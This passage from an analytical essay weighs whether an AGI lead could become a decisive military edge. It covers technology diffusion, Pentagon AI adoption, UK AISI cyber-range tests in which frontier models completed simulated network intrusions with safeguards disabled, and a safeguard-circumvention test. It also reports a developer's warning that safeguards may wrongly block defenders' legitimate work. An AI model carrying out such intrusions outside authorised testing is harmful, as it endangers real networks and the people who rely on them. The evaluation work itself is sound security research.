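Products take time to build because developers must learn from mistakes in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to collect data. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so a company may have to repeat some of this learning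 for each customer.

Adoption figures can make the third stage look faster than it is. A survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, which the health software company Epic sold for detecting sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. A targeting program trained on past air strikes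 could have the same fault, and might look accurate because it had learned where analysts had already found the enemy.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried than many writers about an arms race between countries. They argue that a government that lets companies deploy unsafe AI mostly harms its own citizens, so other governments have little reason to copy it. They compare this with nuclear power, which never produced a race like the one for nuclear weapons. They also observe that American rhetoric about racing China is about building models, and that neither country has rushed to adopt them carelessly.

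However, they exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and different incentives. Their own comparison suggests that a hospital gains nothing when another hospital's patients die, while an army may accept a faulty weapon if it harms the enemy more than its own side. Their evidence from medicine and driving is therefore a weaker guide to what generals will do, although getting a system to work outside the laboratory is much the same technical problem.

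They have since narrowed the argument in another way. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly, but not that its dangers would arrive slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they reply that their view of misuse never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a large institution. It depends instead on defenders having time to prepare. The paper is mainly about criminals and terrorists, but the same concession applies to a small government hacking unit.

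### What electricity did for armies and navies

Jeffrey Ding has the most developed theory of why wide use of a technology matters more than inventing it early. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, which requires many ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant inventors. He rejects the common view that countries rise by dominating the newest industries.

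In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry and made most synthetic dyes. But the United States trained many mechanical engineers and used machine tools across many industries, and it became the leading economy. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American companies and universities spread computing more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States. These cases are good evidence against judging national power by a single industry, but they can't show what would happen if a technology could itself do the engineering needed to adopt it.

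Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply the theory of general-purpose technologies to war. Such a technology keeps improving, has many uses, and brings large benefits only when people redesign other things around it. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, but a great deal once each machine had its own motor and they could rearrange the whole building. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, and the main rise in productivity came only in the 1920s, about 50 years after the first industrial generators.

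The armed forces took about as long. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy put radios on its ships in 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany didn't equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but it took until 1914 for half its battle fleet to have guns that one officer could aim and fire together. Ding and Dafoe also count the US Army's electrically powered machine guns of the 1960s as a late case. That makes the delay look longer than it was, because armies were already using electricity for many things that mattered more.

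The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to make it part of normal operations. Senior officers disliked it because a captain who could receive orders at sea no longer had full control of his ship. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the United States formed one only in 1898, during its war with Spain. Even Fiske wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

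Many people once expected electricity to produce a wonder weapon. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that would kill whole armies at the flip of a switch and so bring peace. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried about rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether one was possible. He thought it unlikely and suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft, which led to British radar. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a technology like electricity changes war mainly through many separate improvements and its effects on industry. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its partly electrified factories were making 30,000 a year.

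The comparison between Britain and Russia is meant to show that a strong industrial base matters. The Russian navy jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904, one of the first uses of electronic warfare, and the Russian military paid for electrical research and training. But Russia had few electrical engineers and imported many essential parts. When it invaded German territory in 1914, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read its unencrypted radio orders, and they captured about 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Russia did much better with submarines, a self-contained weapon that needed a smaller group of specialists. Its best submarines were as good as foreign ones, which suggests that general backwardness doesn't fully explain the failure with radio. Backwardness may still be part of the explanation, though, because Russia depended on Germany for the submarines' engines.

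If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects will come around the 2050s, counting from the advances in deep learning in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe offer this date cautiously because they have studied only one technology in detail and adoption may be getting faster. Armed forces may also adopt individual weapons more quickly. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them by 1913. If AGI produced hundreds of self-contained weapons, 13 years might be a better guide than 40, though even 13 years is much longer than any lead in the AGI argument.

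### Financial cost and organisational upheaval

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw policy on new military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armed forces adopt an innovation sooner when it costs less and disrupts their organisation less. Adoption costs less when they can buy from a civilian market. They cope better with disruption if they experiment a lot, define their purpose broadly and haven't had decades to build up groups with a stake in the old methods.

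His cases include aircraft carriers and suicide bombing. The British navy finished the First World War well ahead of every other navy in flying aircraft from ships. But its admirals continued to treat carriers mainly as support for battleships, and by the early 1940s the American and Japanese navies had learned to use them as the main striking force. Suicide bombing costs very little, but long-established groups such as the Basque separatists of ETA never adopted it, because it would have changed what they asked of their members and supporters.

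AGI would vary greatly on both measures, depending on its use. The ratings below are rough judgements that apply Horowitz's theory.

| Use of AGI | Extra cost | Organisational upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting orders and other paperwork | low | low |
| Finding flaws in enemy software | low | low for an existing cyber unit |
| Sorting intelligence and proposing targets | moderate | moderate, since headquarters need fewer people |
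| Replacing crewed aircraft and ships with drone swarms | high | very high |
| Missile defence against a large attack | very high | moderate |

Companies already pay for most of the research and data centres, so an armed force could get access to AGI fairly cheaply. The United States could also afford most of the weapons, but it would have more trouble persuading an air force led by pilots to give up piloted aircraft. The theory therefore predicts quick adoption for office work and cyberattacks, and slow adoption for the robotic armies that Aschenbrenner describes. Of the uses that could be adopted quickly, only cyberattacks have much chance of being decisive by themselves.

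### Thousands of decisions

Fearon points out that thousands of small decisions lie between a design and a working force, which helps explain why upheaval takes so long. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he distinguishes problems that have a definite answer from problems of getting many people to change what they do. AI has made great progress on the first kind, such as predicting the shape of a protein, and its answers can quickly lead to a new drug. Reorganising an armed force is a problem of the second kind. Branches compete for money, officers protect their careers, and each branch may prefer to hide some of what it knows about its own work.

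Fearon cites results from mathematical economics to argue that no AI could remove this problem. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can combine everyone's rankings of three or more options while meeting a few modest conditions of fairness and consistency. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost any such rule will sometimes reward people for misstating what they want. For example, a navy asked to rank weapons programmes might put a rival service's best project last to protect its own.

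These theorems rule out a perfect procedure but leave room for one much better than armed forces have now. They also don't apply to dictatorship, in which one person's preferences settle everything, and a military hierarchy is closer to that than to an election. A defence secretary can order the air force to buy drones, but still has to rely on people who know more about the details and may want the project to fail. AI could help by checking their claims against maintenance records or test results, so Fearon's argument is a reason to expect delay but can't be used to estimate how much.

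### How armed forces use AI now

American officials say they intend to break this pattern. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. It set up seven projects with named leaders and deadlines, including work on drone swarms and AI agents for planning operations. It also told the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive many internal rules. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfect AI, nearly the opposite of the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor found in hospitals.

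GenAI.mil, a website that gives military staff access to commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon made it available to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and announced about two months later that more than a million had used it. The Pentagon provided access very quickly for such a large organisation, but the number of users has the same weakness as the American survey from 2024, because it includes anyone who asked a chatbot to tidy up a single email.

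Armed forces have also used AI in combat. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it has since grown into a system that combines many sources of intelligence and helps staff choose targets. A US official told Bloomberg that it had helped select targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but it did not report what Claude contributed. The Washington Post reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets for American strikes on Iran, even though the Pentagon was then in open dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. These reports suggest that commercial models reached military operations within a few years of their invention,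 but they don't establish that the operations would have gone worse without the models.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), an independent study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in repeated exercises from 2020 onwards. About 20 people could do targeting work that had needed roughly 2,000 in the Iraq invasion of 2003. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and Maven accounts for only part of the improvement over those 20 years. Even so, the corps changed in about four years, far faster than navies adopted radio. As Ding would expect, engineers worked beside soldiers and revised both the software and the procedures after each exercise.

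Auditors have found less progress in the Pentagon as a whole. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that the department had not defined its AI workforce and so couldn't say how large it was. The Replicator programme, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, but according to press reports it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The new strategy came later and may bring improvement, but Replicator also had senior leaders' personal backing and a short deadline.

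### Whether AGI could shorten the delay

The advocates' best reply is that AGI could do the reorganising itself. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, puts slow diffusion first among six theses it disputes. Unlike electricity, which couldn't train electricians or redesign factories, AGI could write the manuals, tutor every soldier, rehearse new tactics in simulation and supply as many expert engineers as the army had computers to run. This is a strong answer to Ding, whose theory depends on skilled people being scarce, as they were when Fiske had to wait eight years for his corps of electricians.

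It is a weaker answer to the officers who disliked radio. They had the skills available but didn't want to lose authority. A government might get around such officers by setting up a new force, as Ukraine did in 2024 when it created a separate military branch for drones, and a force of robots would have no careers to protect. But the government would then have to trust AI with weapons before it had much experience of the results, and Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations grant such trust only after a system has done well at less important work.

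Suppose armed forces normally take ten years to adopt a technology, with six spent on training, software and planning, and four on budgets, legal authority, field exercises and winning commanders' trust. If AI made the first group of tasks ten times faster and the second twice as fast, adoption would take 2.6 years. Ding and Dafoe's date of the 2050s would then be far too late. But 2.6 years is still much longer than the "weeks" in which Anthropic thinks a state could field a new capability, and longer than the current American lead.

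War would speed up adoption further. The US Navy fully accepted radio only when the First World War, Congress and President Wilson forced it to. In Ukraine, soldiers and small companies test drones at the front and can change them within weeks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, reported in 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight could raise its chance of hitting the target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures rely partly on people who make and use the drones, and hit rates depend heavily on enemy jamming. Russia has adapted as well, so faster adoption has not given either side a decisive advantage. A state that wanted to coerce its rival without a war would have to adopt new technology in peacetime, when officers and legislators feel less pressure to change.

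Some military uses of AGI would need hardly any adoption across the armed forces. In December 1944 the United States created the unit that would drop the atomic bombs on Japan. It had fewer than 2,000 people and carried out the first attack less than eight months later, and the rest of the air force didn't have to change. If AGI produced a weapon that a few hundred specialists could use to disable a rival's forces, the slow adoption of electricity would be an almost irrelevant precedent. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the first superintelligent systems might win through hacking alone depends on hacking being one of these uses.

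### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from exercises against an opponent free to act as it chose. An army could give AI to some units and withhold it from similar ones, then compare how often they won. If the units with AI did much better at once, that would support the advocates. If they improved only after months of changing their procedures, Ding's theory would look stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such tests with professionals in realistic conditions, and say that studies up to early 2025 usually found modest benefits. Those studies used much weaker models than armed forces have now.

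Researchers could also measure how long each new model takes to get from public release to routine use in military operations. If this delay shrank with each generation, that would suggest that the AI was helping with its own adoption, while a constant delay would suggest that people and institutions were slowing adoption. Hours of use, or the number of decisions that changed because of the AI, would be more informative than the number of users.

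Budgets would be more reliable evidence of what an armed force expects from AI. A force that expected AI to replace its older weapons would cancel ships and aircraft, close headquarters and promote officers who had commanded drones. If it bought chatbots and kept everything else, it would be acting like the factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the machines where they were.

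## Whether cyberattack alone could disable a military

Most of the delays in building and adopting new weapons would hardly affect a cyberattack. The weapon is software, so it needs no factories, existing hacking units can use it, and a state can run as many copies as its computers can handle. Cyberattack is therefore the most plausible way to turn a short lead in AI into a sudden military advantage.

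### A million programmers

When Mitre asked senators to imagine a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent, he was worried mainly about the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The US military's main cyber force has about 6,000 people. It has to choose its targets, and a difficult one can take specialists months. A million AI programmers could work on every important network in a rival country at once. They could cover far more targets than the human force, though they wouldn't achieve 150 times as much, because many of them would find the same flaws.

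Mitre thinks a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own, could upset the military balance in key regions. But the victim would still have its missiles, ships and aircraft.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's armed forces, but he doesn't specify which systems would stop working or for how long. A navy that lost its satellite links for a day, for example, would be in trouble but could still fight.

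### Simulated attacks on company networks

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated computer networks, gives a model a goal and counts how often the model reaches it without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

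A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better. It also completed Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer that runs machinery.

Neither network had much defence, so AISI built Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security and no planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models took control of the company's research network in every completed run.

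| Published | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
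| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building the cyber range Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours on AISI's first attempt, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The model's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 such attacks, so a state that had this weapon could copy it cheaply.

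Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The network had automated protection but no people watching it. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

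AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks. This matters much less for judging what a government could do than for judging the danger from criminals, since a government might obtain the same unrestricted version. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve them.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

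### How fast the models are improving

AISI also estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete reliably, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year.

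Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At a doubling every 4.7 months, models would need almost two years to get from 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. But six tasks is a very small sample, and AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long many of its tasks take humans. It also had no task longer than 12 hours, so it couldn't measure how much longer a task the newest models could complete.

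In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. A model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

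*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, was more cautious. It concluded that the model could endanger real systems but had not successfully attacked any "fully hardened targets". Astra had become much better at breaking in, but the report found almost no improvement in evasion, where Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. This would be a serious weakness in a weapon that has to stay hidden until a war begins.

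Hackers already use AI against governments. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch", so it has an interest in portraying the threat as large. None of these reports describes an attack that stopped an armed force from operating.

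### How military systems differ

Armed forces have security teams that look for intruders and can cut them off. In AISI's earlier simulations, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a military network, an alarm could end the attack and warn the defenders of other attacks.

Many military systems have no connection to the internet, so even a superintelligent attacker would need a spy, a supplier or a radio link to get anything inside, and might have to wait for a person to carry its software in. Weapons also often run on specialised hardware. Zero Energy used Windows, which millions of people have studied and written about, whereas the computer in a ship's radar may have secret documentation and no close civilian equivalent. An attacker would probably have to steal the documents or one of the machines before developing a reliable attack.

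However, armed forces also depend on ordinary companies for fuel, railways, ports and cargo ships. Those companies' networks look much more like the ones AISI's models broke into. An attack on them could delay ammunition and reinforcements by days or weeks, which might matter a great deal in a short war, but troops already in place could keep fighting.

To shut down a whole military, an attacker would also have to disable many systems at the same time. Suppose a rival commands its forces through 50 separate networks, and an attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each one. On average 45 would fail, but all 50 would fail only about once in 200 attempts. Disabling 45 might be enough for an attacker about to start a conventional battle, but not if the rival could use any of the other five to order an unacceptable retaliation. The chances might not be independent, either. If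 all the networks used the same software, an attacker might be able to disable them all through a single flaw, but the rival could also protect them all by fixing it.

### Keeping access and causing lasting damage

An attacker usually has to break into military networks before a war and stay hidden until it needs them. Suppose it has secret access to 100 networks, and the defenders close 5 per cent of the remaining openings each month, by finding the intruder or by updating the software for some other reason. After a year, 54 would remain. If AI helped the defenders close 30 per cent a month, only about one would remain. The attacker could use its own AI to find new openings, so the number it held would depend on which side worked faster.

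The damage may not last, either. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, expects attacks on command and communications systems to have only temporary effects. To remove a capability permanently, the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government. He thinks the effects of attacks that damage weapons would probably be temporary too, although replacing the weapons could take a long time. Stuxnet, a program that wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges around 2010, set back Iran's enrichment programme without ending it.

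The attacker also can't be sure that its cyberweapon will work. It can rehearse on a copy of the target, but the copy may be out of date, and a test on the real network might reveal the operation. Threatening to use a hidden flaw would prompt the rival to repair it, so such a weapon would be more useful for starting a war than for winning concessions without one.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

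Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and repair them first. Fearon argues that if AGI greatly improved attack, it should also greatly improve defence, for example by finding every hidden intruder quickly. If both sides had AGI, he thinks the overall effect would be unclear.

Defenders have some advantages, since they can give a model their own source code and let it look for flaws for months without having to hide. But they have to protect every system, because an attacker may need only one opening. Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them, particularly in armed forces, which have to test new software before they trust it in an aircraft or a missile. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems they can't repair, both of which would be difficult for an army with 30-year-old equipment.

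Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. It also began reporting two flaws that Astra had found during testing to the software's maintainers. In a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, the public version of Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, which could hinder defenders.

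This head start is probably a matter of months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the general public while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos. In July 2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks downloadable models with cyber abilities like Astra's may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

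A lead of a few months could still matter, as Aschenbrenner argues. The best current evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, so a state one model behind might be unable to carry out attacks that are routine for the leader. But these results cover only attack, and a slightly weaker model might still be able to find and repair most of the flaws that the leader planned to use.

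A government that wanted a cyber wonder weapon would also have a reason to keep software flaws secret from defenders. China uses much of the same commercial software as the United States, so when an American company repairs a flaw, American military hackers can no longer use it against China. If the US government kept the flaws secret, American hospitals, banks and military bases would remain exposed to anyone else who found them.

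### When one side is penetrated, and when both are

Fearon considers what would happen if AI let both sides break into each other's military systems. Neither could be confident of carrying out a complex operation. If a missile failed to launch, its crew wouldn't know whether the enemy had interfered or the missile was faulty. He thinks this could be a "mild force for peace", because starting a war would become riskier. But a government that expected to lose access to its enemy's systems soon might be tempted to attack before that happened.

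The danger is greater if only one side can disable the other's military by cyberattack. Fearon imagines a state whose AI removes every intruder from its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications, surveillance and targeting. He thinks this could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, "at least in the short run". He doesn't know whether this scenario is realistic, or whether the victim would notice in advance and the attacker would lose the advantage of surprise. He recommends that armed forces invest now in backup communications and secure control systems.

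In a war over Taiwan, for instance, an American cyberattack might blind China's radars and cut off its invasion fleet for three days. The fleet would then be much easier to sink, but the United States would need enough missiles, submarines and aircraft within range to do it. If it didn't have them, the fleet could continue its crossing once Chinese technicians restored the systems.

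## How rivals copy and counter a new capability

A rival can copy a new weapon by getting the same weapon itself, or counter it by making it less useful to the state that has it. If an American cyberweapon disabled China's radars, technicians who got them working again would counter it, even if China had no such weapon of its own. Copying an advanced AI takes huge numbers of scarce chips, but a state may be able to counter a weapon with nets, spades or a change of routine.

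### Four ways to copy an AI model

A rival can develop an equally good model itself. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has worked on its GLM language models for years. A research group at Tsinghua University released the first in March 2021, well before ChatGPT. When Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as leading public American models, the Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* said the simplest explanation was that Z.ai is very good at its work.

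A rival can also steal a finished model. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected American advances in algorithms to eventually help as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and he thought Chinese spies could steal them with little difficulty. He warned that if China also stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, finish first. He was judging security as it stood in 2024, and laboratories may have improved it since.

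A country that stole a model would still need computers to run it. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its chip restrictions, a policy Anthropic supports. On that estimate, China could run one copy of a stolen model for about every 11 that the United States ran.

The third method is distillation, in which developers train their own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Finally, a developer may release a model's weights openly. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

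Distillation and open release work only while the leader lets outsiders use its best models. A government that kept its most capable system for military use would stop both. The gaps researchers measure today, in a largely commercial market, may therefore be smaller than the gap in a secret military race.

### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, so how far they trail the frontier roughly indicates China's position. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was four months behind on average, as measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent leading model that wasn't clearly better than the best open one. The average lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older model. The average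 difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and American companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

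In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI had only a few of these simulations, so it treats the larger figure as weaker evidence. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A long attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was clearly less capable on these attacks.

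The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) similarly judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 differ on how close Chinese AI models are to American ones. In October, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 9 per cent in May. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese laboratories might fall nine months behind because they were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to distil American models.

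| Published | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | open models, general ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | open models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | open models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
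| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, general ability | possibly 9 months |

The 3 per cent figure is the least informative because it doesn't show how long DeepSeek would need to catch up. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. On a different index, which Tom's Hardware cites, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. Most of the evidence fits a gap of four to nine months, and the gap probably widened towards the end of 2026.

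### Why a few months might still be enough

Advocates mainly reply that a gap of a few months is small at today's pace but could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner argues. If progress became ten times faster and the follower stayed four months behind, it would lack 40 months of progress at the old pace, and Epoch AI's 8-point gap would grow to 80 points. By comparison, only 32 points separate GPT-4 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three years later.

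This is a good reply to the claim that close competition now rules out a decisive lead later. But the follower would have an intelligence explosion too, if it had enough computers. Suppose the leader's explosion ran from January to June and then slowed as it reached physical limits, while the follower's ran from May to October. The leader would be far ahead from spring until autumn, and would have to win the war or gain some other lasting advantage before the gap mostly closed. That might be possible by hacking, but it would be much harder with weapons that the leader first had to test, manufacture and train its forces to use.

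Anthropic expects the gap to last longer, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which then make its chips more productive. If so, the follower's intelligence explosion might be slower as well as later. Theft could shorten the gap. A rival that stole the leader's model in January would lose almost no time, though it would still have fewer computers to run it on.

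### Making a weapon less useful

A rival that can't copy a weapon in time may still be able to counter it. One common method is dispersal. After Ukraine received American HIMARS rocket launchers in mid-2022 and began destroying Russian ammunition depots, Russia split up its stores and moved many of them out of range, which meant its trucks had further to drive.

Forces can also hide by staying off the radio or using covers that mask their heat. Decoys give the enemy something else to shoot at. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of HIMARS launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Jamming drowns out the radio or satellite signals that a weapon relies on.

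Randomised movement makes good intelligence go out of date. Suppose a missile launcher moves every hour to one of 20 shelters, chosen at random, and the enemy needs two hours to strike after spotting it. However good its sensors and predictions were, the enemy would have to hit all 20 shelters to be sure of destroying the launcher. It could avoid this only by striking faster. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also lists decoys and randomisation among the ways to protect nuclear forces.

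These methods all have drawbacks. Dispersed troops take longer to gather for an attack, and units that stay off the radio are harder to command. Jamming reveals the jammer's position and may disrupt friendly equipment.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence of how quickly armies counter new weapons. The Republic of Agora (2025) traces drones back to the First World War and argues that what changed in Ukraine was their number.

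| New weapon | Response | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, a satellite-guided shell used by Ukraine | Russian jamming | 6 weeks to several months |
| Fibre-optic drones, used in large numbers by Russia from August 2024 | Ukraine's own fibre-optic drones | 6 months |
| Shahed attack drones, used by Russia from September 2022 | cheap Ukrainian interceptor drones in quantity | nearly 3 years |

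The Excalibur shell relied on the same kind of satellite signals as many drones. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told a congressional committee in 2024 that the shell's success rate in Ukraine had fallen from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. The *Washington Post*, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, described a similar fall over several months. Russia could respond quickly because it already had powerful jammers and only had to adapt them.

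Both armies also jammed the radio links of small attack drones. Russia responded by controlling some of its drones through a long optical fibre that unwinds in flight and can't be jammed. Ukraine copied the idea within about six months. By the spring of 2025 both sides were also hanging nets over supply roads, which worked against both radio-controlled and fibre-optic drones.

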